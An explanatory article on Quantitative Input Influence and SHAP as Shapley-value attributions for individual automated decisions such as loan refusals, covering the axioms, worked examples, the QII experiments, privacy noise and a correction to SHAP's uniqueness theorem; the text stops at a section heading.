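# Quantitative Input Influence (QII) and SHAP as explanations of individual decisions

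## Explaining one decision, and the Shapley value

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) and SHAP explain a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the refusal of a loan application. Each method gives every input feature (income, age, missed payments) a number for how much it influenced the outcome. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposed QII as a basis for reports that an organisation could issue alongside its automated decisions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in 2017. Both methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

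### Scores, decisions and kinds of explanation

In automated lending, a model usually computes a score from the applicant's features, and the lender decides by comparing that score with a threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, the average applicant scores 610, and the lender refuses an applicant who scores 480. An attribution accounts for the 130-point gap between her score and the average by giving each feature a signed share: −150 for missed payments, −60 for income and +80 for her long time with one employer.

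The figure of −150 means that her payment record lowered the model's score by 150 points compared with the average applicant. It doesn't show whether missed payments actually predict default. It also means little without the comparison, since a different reference point would give different shares.

A feature can have a sizeable share of the score without changing the decision, as the applicant's income does here. If the model adds up points, moving her income to the average would raise her score to 540, and the lender would still refuse her. Moving her payment record to the average instead would raise it to 630, and the lender would approve her. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues more generally that a feature with a large weight for the prediction may have no effect on the decision, and that weights alone do not tell people whether and how a feature influences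 it. One way to reduce this problem is to explain the decision directly, coding approval as 1 and refusal as 0, as Datta and colleagues do for individual outcomes. Sundararajan and Najmi also use a loan applicant as their example in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), but they explain the score.

Other forms of explanation start from the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the features that would have altered the outcome ("with an average payment record, you would have got the loan"). *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes this form for automated decisions under European data protection law. A rule gives conditions that are enough, or nearly enough, to produce the outcome whatever the remaining features are ("applicants with three missed payments and an income below the average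 are almost always refused"). *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) gives a procedure for finding such rules for any black-box model, with a high-probability guarantee that they hold. An attribution gives every feature a sign and a size, but it does not show what change would lead to approval or which conditions are sufficient for refusal.

### Why one feature at a time is not enough

Before 2010, general explanation methods computed such numbers by hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the output changed. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) showed with a small example how this goes wrong. The logical expression "1 OR 1" has the result 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so the method gives both values a contribution of zero and leaves the result unexplained.

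The same thing happens at a lender that approves anyone with either a guarantor or a house. An applicant who has both is still approved if either one is removed, so a one-at-a-time method would assign no influence to either. Detecting their influence requires removing both together and, in general, considering every subset of the features. That yields $2^n$ numbers for $n$ features, which then have to be reduced to $n$, a problem game theorists had already studied.

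### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a payoff $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, meaning any subset of the players. The empty coalition has payoff $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not include $i$ is the change in payoff when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

Suppose player 1 earns 10 alone, player 2 earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. The Shapley value splits the 50 by averaging each player's marginal contribution over the two orders in which they can join, since there is no reason to prefer either order. Player 1 contributes 10 if she joins first and 30 if she joins second, because the payoff then rises from 20 to 50. Player 2 contributes 20 if he joins first and 40 if he joins second. Player 1 therefore gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20, and player 2 gets (20 + 40)/2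 = 30.

For $n$ players there are $n!$ orders. Writing $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\sigma)$ for the players who come before $i$ in the order $\sigma$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \left[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\sigma) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\sigma)) \right].$$

Many orders put the same set of players in front of $i$. If that set is $S$, its members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways. Grouping the orders by $S$ gives the other common form of the definition:

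$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

As Datta and colleagues explain, a coalition's weight is the probability of drawing it by picking a size between 0 and $n-1$ at random, then picking a coalition of that size at random from the other players. With three players, the empty coalition and the coalition of both others each have weight 1/3, and the two one-player coalitions each have weight 1/6.

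### What makes it unique

Averaging over orders is only one way of dividing a payoff. The case for it rests on a theorem of Shapley's, according to which exactly one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
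- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to $v(N)$, the payoff of all players together.
- **Additivity.** If one game's payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in two other games, each player's share is the sum of her shares in those two.

Efficiency rules out some otherwise sensible candidates, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. In a three-player game that is worth 1 when all three take part and 0 otherwise, each player makes a difference to one of the four possible coalitions of the other two. Each player's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, and the three values add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, which add up to 1.

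*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proves uniqueness with games that assign a fixed value to any coalition containing a certain group and zero to every other coalition. The axioms determine each player's share in such a game. Players outside the group are dummies and get zero, while the group's members are interchangeable and split the value equally. Every game is a sum of games like this in exactly one way, and by additivity a player's share in the whole game is the sum of their shares in the parts. The two-player game breaks into 10 that needs only player 1, 20 that needs only player 2, and a further 20 that needs both. Player 1 gets 10 plus half of the joint 20, and player 2 gets 20 plus the other half, for totals of 20 and 30, as before.

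Additivity is also the axiom that people question. Datta and colleagues write that it "makes little intuitive sense" for influence, because it would imply that multiplying the measured quantity by a constant multiplies every feature's influence too. They prefer a characterisation that Peyton Young proved in 1985, which replaces both additivity and dummy with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, her share must be at least as large too. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the theorem that the Shapley value is the only allocation that is symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is a natural requirement for explanations. If a person receives reports on two loan applications, and gender had a consistently larger effect in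 one of them, that report should show the larger number for gender.

The dummy axiom follows from symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. In a game where every coalition has value zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A dummy's marginal contributions are the same as in that game, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives her zero as well.

Young's theorem gives a different argument for the Shapley value but doesn't change the attributions, since it picks out the same rule, which still satisfies additivity. The objection about constants is weaker than it looks, because efficiency alone already makes the total attribution grow by the same factor. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the stronger condition of linearity by arguing that an attribution forces a linear form onto the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. If a lender averages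 the scores of two models, it seems reasonable that the attributions should average too.

### A model is not yet a game

All of this assumes that the function $v$ has been defined. When the players are features, the payoff of the full coalition is the applicant's score minus some reference score, because that is the difference to be explained. The payoffs of the other coalitions are harder to define, because most credit models need a value in every field and can't compute a score from, say, the applicant's income alone. Someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and that decision determines the rest of $v$.

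Uniqueness therefore holds only once the game is fixed. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compared several methods based on the Shapley axioms and found that they give markedly different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of games renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, because the theorem holds for each game. But the theorem does not help us choose between games, so the axioms cannot settle a dispute about what it means for a feature to be absent.

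The word "dummy" can also be misleading. The dummy axiom concerns players in the game, while a dummy feature is one that never affects the model's output. Depending on the value function, a dummy feature may not be a dummy player.

### The first applications to single predictions

In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated a feature as absent by retraining the classifier without it, which required the original training data and a new model for every subset of features. In their 2010 paper, they kept the original model and averaged its outputs over every possible combination of values for the absent features, treating all combinations as equally likely. The payoff of a coalition was that average minus the average output when every feature is absent.

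For "1 OR 1" with both values hidden, three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the expected result is 3/4. Knowing either value, or both, makes the result certain, so every non-empty coalition has a payoff of 1/4. Whichever value comes first in the order gets the whole 1/4 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over both orders gives them equal shares of 1/8. The size of the shares depends on how hidden values are replaced. If a hidden value always became 0, the expected result with both hidden would be 0, and the shares would be 1/2 each.

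To avoid going through all subsets, they sampled. For each sample, they put the features in a random order and picked a random stand-in case. They copied the applicant's values into the stand-in for every feature that came before feature $i$, then recorded how much the output changed when they also copied in feature $i$. The average of these changes approaches the Shapley value. However many features there are, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. In their tests on artificial data, around a thousand samples per feature gave a fairly low error.

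*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses one method for both classification and regression. For a linear model, each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In the model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, a case at $x_1 = 1/2$, $x_2 = 1/3$ has contributions of +1 and −1. These cancel, so the output equals the average of 4 even though both features contribute.

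They began from a more general definition, the expected output given the known values, and then restricted themselves to statistically independent features. The uniform distribution of 2010 was a special case. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) points out that other distributions would have worked equally well as long as the features were independent. Real applicants' features are rarely independent; income tends to rise with age, for example. When features are correlated, the general definition and the simplified one can give different answers.

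### The moving company

Datta and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a moving company that uses a model to screen applicants. Sex and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they are correlated with each other and with who gets hired. An observer can't tell from hiring figures alone which of them the model uses. The difference matters legally because under US discrimination law the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

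Merrick and Taly reduced the example to two yes-or-no features and two models. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who are good lifters. Both models output 1 for "hire" and 0 for "do not hire".

| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Model 1: hire men | Model 2: hire men who can lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
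| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In this population, 90% of applicants are men and half of all applicants are good lifters. None of the women are good lifters, though both models would still produce an output for such a woman. Lifting ability is a dummy feature in the model that hires men, while the two features are interchangeable in the other model.

Suppose the applicant is a man who lifts well, and both models recommend him. To treat the men-only model as a game, we need a payoff for the coalition that contains his lifting ability but not his sex. A conditional value function draws the missing sex from applicants who also lift well, so it always fills in "male". An interventional value function draws it from all applicants, so it fills in "male" nine times out of ten.

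## QII: influence measured by randomising features

Datta and colleagues replace each applicant's sex with a value drawn at random from all applicants. This breaks the correlation between sex and lifting ability, so any change in the decisions must come from the model's use of the sex field.

In the QII paper's version of the moving-company example, the model approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces the sex on each woman's form with a random one, keeping everything else the same, and the number of approvals doesn't change. She then restores the original forms and randomises lifting ability instead, and approvals of women rise by 20%. She concludes that lifting ability has more influence than sex on whether this model approves women, even if the hiring figures strongly favour men.

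To measure QII, an analyst must be able to run the model on any input and see the output, and she needs the data on which the model operates. She doesn't need the code, as Anupam Datta pointed out in *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable*, a 2016 Carnegie Mellon University announcement. An employer or a lender has this access to its own model, and an oversight body might obtain it. Researchers who study a web service from outside usually don't have it, because they control only some of the inputs and know little about the other users.

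Datta and colleagues call their measures causal, but their experiments change only the model's inputs. Changing an entry on a form shows how that entry affects the model's output, but not how sex affects strength or whether strong people make better movers. Some of the altered forms may also describe combinations of traits that almost no real applicant has.

### The influence of a single feature

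Let $c$ be a classifier that outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Draw a person $X$ at random from the population and a second person $U$ independently of the first, and write $X_{-i}U_i$ for the first person with feature $i$ taken from the second. If $Q$ is the quantity of interest, meaning whatever aspect of the model's behaviour the analyst wants to explain, the influence of feature $i$ is the change in $Q$ when the feature becomes random:

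$$\iota^Q(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

To explain the decision about one applicant with features $x$, the quantity of interest is her own outcome. The formula then becomes

$$\iota_{\text{ind}}^{x}(i) = c(x) - \Pr[c(x_{-i}U_i) = 1].$$

The model that hires only men who can lift accepts the man who lifts well. If his sex is replaced with a random draw, it will be female one time in ten, and the model will then reject him, so his sex has an influence of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If his lifting ability is randomised instead, it will be poor half the time, so its influence is 0.5. Under the model that hires all men and no women, his sex again has an influence of 0.1, and his lifting ability has an influence of 0.

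For a woman whom the men-only model rejects, the influence of sex is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The minus sign means that her sex counted against her. Datta and colleagues also define a variant without signs, which measures how often the person's actual outcome would change:

$$\iota_{\text{ind-act}}^{x}(i) = \Pr[c(x_{-i}U_i) \neq c(x)].$$

This is the probability that feature $i$ is pivotal to her classification, and here it is 0.9. Its average over the population measures how much the feature matters to the model in general. In the men-only model the average for sex is 0.18, because the probability is 0.9 for women, who are a tenth of the applicants, and 0.1 for men.

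The rule depends on sex for men and women alike, but the woman's influence is 0.9 and the man's is 0.1 because most of the people from whom replacement values are drawn are men. Randomising the man's sex therefore rarely changes it. QII measures how much an applicant's value matters given the values that other people have, so a common value tends to get a small number even if the model depends on it completely.

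### Why single features are not enough

Suppose a classifier approves only people who are old and have a high income, and it refuses someone who is young and has a low income. Randomising only her age or only her income doesn't change the decision, because the other feature still rules out approval. As in the guarantor-or-house problem, both features get zero influence because either one is enough to decide the outcome, which here is refusal.

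The same result is surprisingly common in real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a standard extract of US census records that lists people's personal attributes and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They computed influences for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, every feature had an influence of exactly zero, so a report based on one feature at a time would have shown no feature that mattered.

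They therefore extend the definition from one feature to a set $S$:

$$\iota^Q(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

All the replacement values for $S$ come from the same randomly chosen person. Correlations within the set survive, while correlations between the set and the remaining features do not. The marginal influence of feature $i$, given that the features in $S$ are already random, is the extra effect of randomising $i$ as well:

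$$\iota^Q(i, S) = \iota^Q(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota^Q(S).$$

The second model hires only men who can lift, so it rejects a woman who cannot. Randomising either feature alone leaves her rejected. Randomising both replaces her sex and lifting ability with those of a random applicant, who has a 50% chance of being a man who can lift, so the pair has an influence of 0.5 on her actual outcome. The marginal influence of sex is 0 when her lifting ability is fixed and 0.5 when it is randomised.

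A feature's marginal influence thus depends on the set it is added to, and there is no obvious reason to report one value rather than another. Datta and colleagues treat the influence of a set as its payoff in a cooperative game and average each feature's marginal influences with the Shapley value. The rejected woman gets 0.25 for sex and 0.25 for lifting ability. For the man who can lift, randomising sex has an effect of 0.1 if it comes first and 0 if lifting ability is already random, an average of 0.05. Randomising lifting ability has an effect of 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. The rule needs both features equally, but lifting ability has nine times the influence of sex because good lifters are much rarer than men in this population.

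In both cases the shares add up to 0.5. The efficiency axiom requires them to add up to the influence of randomising every feature, which is the probability that a random person gets the opposite outcome. Datta and colleagues find this natural, since changing someone's features is unlikely to change her outcome if nearly everybody gets the same one. But if a lender refuses 95% of applications, the shares add up to only 0.05 for a refused applicant, compared with 0.95 for an approved one. The ranking of features may still be informative, but small shares don't show that the model had no clear grounds for refusal.

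### Choosing how to average

Datta and colleagues prefer Young's monotonicity axiom to additivity. A year earlier, two of them had published a stronger objection to additivity than the one about constants, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), written with Amit Datta and Ariel Procaccia. The four wanted a measure of how much a feature matters across a whole dataset that satisfied a strong form of symmetry, in which renaming a feature's values (calling men "women" and the reverse) changes nothing. They proved that any measure satisfying this requirement, additivity and the dummy axiom must give every feature an influence of zero.

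For example, suppose one model gives a point to everyone who owns a home, and another gives a point to everyone who doesn't. Swapping the two labels turns one model into the other, so home ownership must have equal influence in both. The sum of the two models gives everybody one point, so in the sum home ownership is a dummy feature with no influence. Under additivity the two equal influences must add up to zero, so each is zero. The general proof splits any dataset into pieces that each give a value of 1 to a single combination of features and 0 to all others, then argues the same way.

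The impossibility argument applies to features as a whole and, as the 2015 paper notes, does not hold for the influence of a particular value, such as being female. A report on one person is closer to the second case, because she either owns a home or does not, and owning one can raise her result in one model and lower it in the other. The argument therefore explains the authors' wariness about additivity better than it justifies rejecting it for individual attributions.

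For the dataset-wide problem they replaced additivity with a condition on combining observations. If someone compares the approved cases first with one group of refused cases and then with a separate group, the influences from the two comparisons should add up to the influence in the combined data, and likewise with the roles of approved and refused cases reversed. Up to a constant factor, only one measure meets this condition together with symmetry and the dummy axiom:

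$$\chi_i = \sum_{a} \sum_{b} \left| v(a_{-i}, b) - v(a) \right|,$$

where $a$ runs over the profiles in the data, $b$ over the possible values of feature $i$, and $v$ gives the classification. The measure counts how often a change in feature $i$ alone changes the outcome. If every feature has two values and the data contain all possible profiles, it is the Banzhaf index without its usual scaling.

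The same researchers tried the measure on Google's display advertising. They simulated 1,200 users with random settings for gender, age and language, collected 32,451 advertisements from a news page, and kept the 55 advertisements that had appeared more than 100 times. Across these 55, the three settings had similar influence, at 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language. The highest influence for any single advertisement was 0.167, for language on an advertisement in Spanish. The result is reassuring, but the question was an easy one, and the researchers call the experiment "illustrative rather than informative".

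Outside such a controlled test, the 2015 measure may have nothing to count, because ordinary data may not contain any two people who differ in only one feature. QII avoids this problem by constructing the missing profiles and running the model on them. It also randomises several features together and accounts for how common each value is.

In an appendix, Datta and colleagues discuss two alternatives to the Shapley value, including the Banzhaf index. This index weights all sets of features equally, and most sets contain about half the features, so it mainly reflects a feature's effect on medium-sized sets. Datta and colleagues suggest using it where large sets of features drive the outcomes, and the Shapley value where even small sets might. Under the Banzhaf index, merging two features into one also leaves their combined influence unchanged. That could be useful for the Adult data, which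 record a person's schooling both as a category and as a number.

The Deegan-Packel index considers only sets that can change an outcome but could not if any member were removed, and it divides the credit for each set equally among its members. It works only when every set either changes the outcome or does not, with no probabilities in between. Datta and colleagues connect it with Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's theory of responsibility, in which each voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6 because five other people would have to switch sides before her vote mattered. Datta and colleagues calculate that the Deegan-Packel index is also 1/6, but this appears to be a mistake. The voters' indices always add up to 1, so eleven identical voters must have 1/11 each, and the two measures are less similar than the example suggests.

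### The four parts of a transparency report

These definitions leave several things open, and Datta and colleagues collect them in what they call a transparency schema. Anyone who designs a report has to settle four matters:

| Element | What it settles | Choice for individual reports | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Which behaviour to explain | One person's outcome | The gap in approval rates between two groups |
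| Intervention distribution | Where the replacement values come from | The whole dataset | The features of one other person |
| Difference measure | How to compare the behaviour before and after | Subtraction | A distance between two probability distributions |
| Aggregation | How to combine a feature's effects across sets | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |

The choice of replacement values depends on the question. Someone who asks why the lender refused her is probably asking about applicants in general, so random draws from the dataset are suitable. If she asks why it refused her and approved her neighbour, the replacement values should be the neighbour's. When the output isn't a single number, as with a classifier that decides partly at random, the analyst needs a difference measure other than subtraction. Sarpong and Commey consider QII important because it separates the question about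 influence from the method of estimating the answer. A score is meaningful only after the analyst has specified how she changes the features, which the schema requires.

The quantity of interest can also describe groups. To study discrimination, Datta and colleagues use the difference between the approval rates of a protected group and everyone else, and measure how that gap changes when a feature is randomised. They prefer the difference to the ratio of the two rates, which US employment guidance uses, because the ratio is unstable when few people are approved. In the Adult data, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.09, while randomising gender itself narrowed it by 0.07. In a second dataset, on arrests, randomising people's history of drug use widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the classifier's use of that feature made its decisions more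 equal. (The signs in the published charts are the opposite of what the definition gives, so the directions here follow the paper's description.) A feature of this kind can explain a disparity even if the model never receives the protected attribute.

### The experiments

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two applications they built. One uses the Adult data to predict whether a person has a high income, a prediction that a lender could conceivably use in credit decisions. The other, which they present as a stand-in for predictive policing, predicts whether a person has a history of arrests. It uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which followed Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Neither application was deployed, so the results show how the measures behave but are not evidence about any real lender or police force.

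The first experiment compared QII with ordinary measures of association. They trained each classifier twice, with and without gender as an input, and measured how gender was related to the output. Mutual information, one of these measures, expresses how much knowing a person's gender reduces uncertainty about the classifier's output. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the results were as follows:

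| Measure | Income, with gender | Income, without gender | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Average QII of gender | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

Withholding gender hardly changed the first two measures, because features such as marital status carry much of the same information. The other three types of classifier showed the same pattern. A measure of group disparity changed more, but in no consistent direction. For decision trees, it fell from 0.335 to 0.228 on the arrest data and rose from 0.302 to 0.377 on the income data.

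The zeros in the bottom row were certain in advance, since a model's output cannot depend on a field it never receives. The experiment does show that measures of association cannot distinguish a model that uses gender from one that doesn't. But a QII of zero does not show that a model is free of gender disparities. The income classifier's output was about as closely correlated with gender after the field was removed as before, and a woman who wants to know whether women do worse under the model would learn more from that correlation than from the QII.

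Datta and colleagues also tested QII on discrimination they had built in themselves, so they knew what it should find. They gave everyone in the Adult data a random ZIP code, then made the classifier reject all members of the protected group in a fraction of the codes. As that fraction rose, the average influence of gender rose almost in proportion, and the influence of marital status fell. QII can therefore detect discrimination that affects people only in some places, at least when the classifier rejects everyone in the group there.

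### Mr. X, Mr. Y and Mr. Z

The individual reports explain why a decision forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, gave three people unexpected results. Mr. X is a 23-year-old craft worker from Vietnam who left school in the 11th grade and has never married. The model puts him in the low-income class despite capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are in that class, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. In his report, marital status, relationship (his position in the household) and education counted most against him, while his capital gains counted most in his favour.

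Mr. Y works in fishing, has only a preschool education and reports capital gains of $41,310. The model also classes him as low-income, mainly because of his occupation. The dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number. In his chart, the category sits near the end that favours a high income, but the number comes second only to occupation among the features that counted against him. Datta and colleagues remark that his lack of schooling seems to matter little to the classifier, which is true only of the category. When two features record the same fact, a reader who checks only one can easily get the wrong impression.

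The third case, from the arrest data, is Mr. Z, a Black man born in 1984 with no history of smoking or drug use. The classifier nevertheless predicts that he has been arrested. Race, birth year and gender had the most influence on this prediction. Randomising race breaks its correlation with the other features, so the influence measured for race shows that the model uses it directly. The QII paper rightly describes this behaviour as problematic.

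The three cases are fairly weak evidence for QII, though someone in Mr. Z's position would understandably want such a report. The researchers chose the cases themselves and did not ask anyone like Mr. X whether the chart answered his question. There is also no independent record of the models' reasons to check the rankings against.

### Samples and running time

Calculating the measures exactly would mean going through every possible replacement and every set of features. Datta and colleagues sample both. Each influence lies within a known range, so a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true value. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

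$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of missing, that comes to about 18,500. The number does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a lender with ten million customers needs no more samples than one with ten thousand.

The reported timings use 37,000 samples, a more cautious figure, on an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory. A report on one person with Shapley averaging took about 7 seconds for logistic regression, 8 for a decision tree and 9 for a decision forest. It took 2,522 seconds, or 42 minutes, for a kernel support vector machine, which compares each new case with many stored ones. The Banzhaf index took about as long as the Shapley value for all four models. The running time depends mostly on how quickly the model returns a prediction, because the method queries it many times.

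### Privacy

A report to one applicant uses many other people's records, and its numbers might reveal something about them. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one person's record makes little difference to the probability of any published result. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the measure's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. The parameter $\varepsilon$, unrelated to the sampling error above, sets how strict the guarantee is. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it stricter and requires more noise.

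Individual reports have very low sensitivity. With $n$ records, one record can change the influence of a set by at most $1/n$, and the Shapley average by at most $2/n$. The Adult data contain 32,561 people, so the Shapley limit is about 0.00006, and noise on that scale would be negligible compared with an influence of 0.1. Sampling also helps, because any given record may not be in the sample.

The approach fails for disparities that involve small groups, because the sensitivity is two divided by the number of people in the smaller group. A group of 300 therefore needs about a hundred times as much noise as one of 30,000. Datta and colleagues treat a result as useless once the noise exceeds 0.005, and they report how often that happens at $\varepsilon = 1$. Their percentages are lower than those calculated from their noise formula, so the table gives both the reported and the calculated percentages.

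| Racial group in the Adult data | People | Reported share of useless results | Share implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,124 | Practically 0 | 0.04% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.006% | 7% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 8% | 46% |
| Other | 271 | 13% | 51% |

On either calculation, the noise distorts findings about the smallest minorities most, and an audit of discrimination may be especially important for these groups. More data about them or a weaker privacy guarantee would help, but both have drawbacks.

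The proofs also cover one measure at a time. A lender that sends every applicant a number for each feature publishes many results from the same records, and under the usual accounting the privacy losses add up. To stay within its limit on total privacy loss, the lender would have to add more noise to each report.

Later research has examined what explanations reveal in practice, including through membership inference, a common attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A 2025 review, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, finds that methods that alter the inputs, as QII does, resist this attack comparatively well. These methods query the model at points unlike the training data, which may also make their explanations less faithful.

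The noise in QII protects the people who supply the replacement values. It was not designed to hide the applicant's own features from someone who obtains her report. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and concluded that the explanations themselves are sensitive data. In one attack it describes, a customer queries a service with inputs she chooses and learns to infer features from Shapley values. She then uses this method on other customers' shared, leaked or stolen reports. A QII report with Shapley averaging contains the same kind of numbers, so a lender would need to guard it much like the application form.

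## SHAP: a prediction divided into contributions, and how they are computed

By 2017 there were many methods for explaining single predictions, and users had little basis for choosing among them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that six of these methods, including QII, produce explanations of the same form. They also argued that only one explanation of this form has three properties they considered desirable, and called the numbers in it SHAP values.

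### One form for six methods

In this form, the explanation is itself a small model. It has a switch $z'_i$ for each of $M$ features, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and it adds up a number for each feature that is switched on:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i.$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is absent. A rule, $h_x$, turns a set of switches into an input for the original model. For a photograph, the rule might replace a switched-off part of the image with the average of the neighbouring pixels. For a loan application, it has to put some value in the switched-off field.

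Three of the six methods already used Shapley values: QII, the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and an older technique by Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin that retrains a linear model on every subset of the features. LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation did not. LIME alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. DeepLIFT takes the difference between a neural network's output and its output for a reference input, and traces that difference back through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a reference in which every neuron's activation is zero.

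The shared form is a weak condition because any list of numbers with a starting value fits it, even if the numbers are random. Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP therefore depends on the three properties.

### Three properties and a theorem that needed repair

The first property, local accuracy, requires the constant and the attributions to add up to the model's output, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$. This is the efficiency axiom in different notation. The second, missingness, requires a feature that is missing from the original input to have an attribution of zero. On a loan application with every field filled in, all the switches are on, so this condition has no effect.

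The third property, consistency, is Young's strong monotonicity applied to two models instead of two games. If a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same from one model to the other, its attribution must not fall.

According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties once $h_x$ is fixed. They relied on Young's theorem, which also requires symmetry, and claimed that symmetry follows from consistency. In his bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, David van Batenburg showed that it does not. His counterexample puts the features in one fixed order and gives each its marginal contribution in that order. These attributions add up correctly and are consistent, because each is a single marginal contribution and can't fall if all of that feature's marginal contributions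 rise or stay the same. But suppose a model outputs 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 3 with both. The first feature in the order gets 1 and the second gets 2, although they are interchangeable.

The published formula also has errors. It weights each coalition by

$$\frac{|z'|!\,(M-|z'|-1)!}{M!}$$

but applies this weight to coalitions that already include the feature, when it belongs to the coalition before the feature joins. For the coalition of all $M$ features, the formula as printed requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. It also counts missing features in $M$. Van Batenburg gives an example with two present features and one missing one, in which the attributions should add up to 2 but the formula makes them add up to 1.

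His corrected theorem adds symmetry as a fourth condition and applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. Without that restriction, symmetry can contradict missingness, since a missing feature may be interchangeable with a present one that should receive nonzero credit. With these changes, the Shapley values are again the only solution.

The correction matters more for the argument than for the numbers people compute, because the standard Shapley weights were never in doubt. But the three published properties would allow a lender to assign contributions in a fixed order, age first and income second, for every applicant. Anyone who wants to rule this out has to defend symmetry separately.

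### One applicant's output, line by line

The applicant from the start of the report scored 480, while the average applicant scored 610. Her SHAP output would look like this:

| Line | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | | 610 |
| Time with employer | +80 | 690 |
| Income | −60 | 630 |
| Missed payments | −150 | 480 |

The first line is the constant $\phi_0$, often called the base value. It is the same for every applicant whom the lender compares with the same reference distribution. The next line is the contribution of her long time with one employer, which raised her score by 80 points, averaged over all the orders in which the three features could be added. Her income then lowers the score by 60 points and her missed payments lower it by 150, which leaves her actual score.

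The running totals look like the scores of someone about whom the lender knows only part of the application, but in general they aren't. Suppose the model takes off 50 extra points when missed payments and a low income occur together. The values of the eight coalitions might then be:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 610 |
| Missed payments | 485 |
| Income | 575 |
| Time with employer | 690 |
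| Missed payments, income | 400 |
| Missed payments, time with employer | 565 |
| Income, time with employer | 655 |
| All three | 480 |

The average score is 655 when only her income and her time with her employer are known, but the running total after those two lines is 630. The 25-point gap is half of the 50-point penalty, which the Shapley value divides equally between missed payments and income. The income line therefore already includes 25 points that the model takes off only because she also missed payments.

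### From conditional expectations to random replacements

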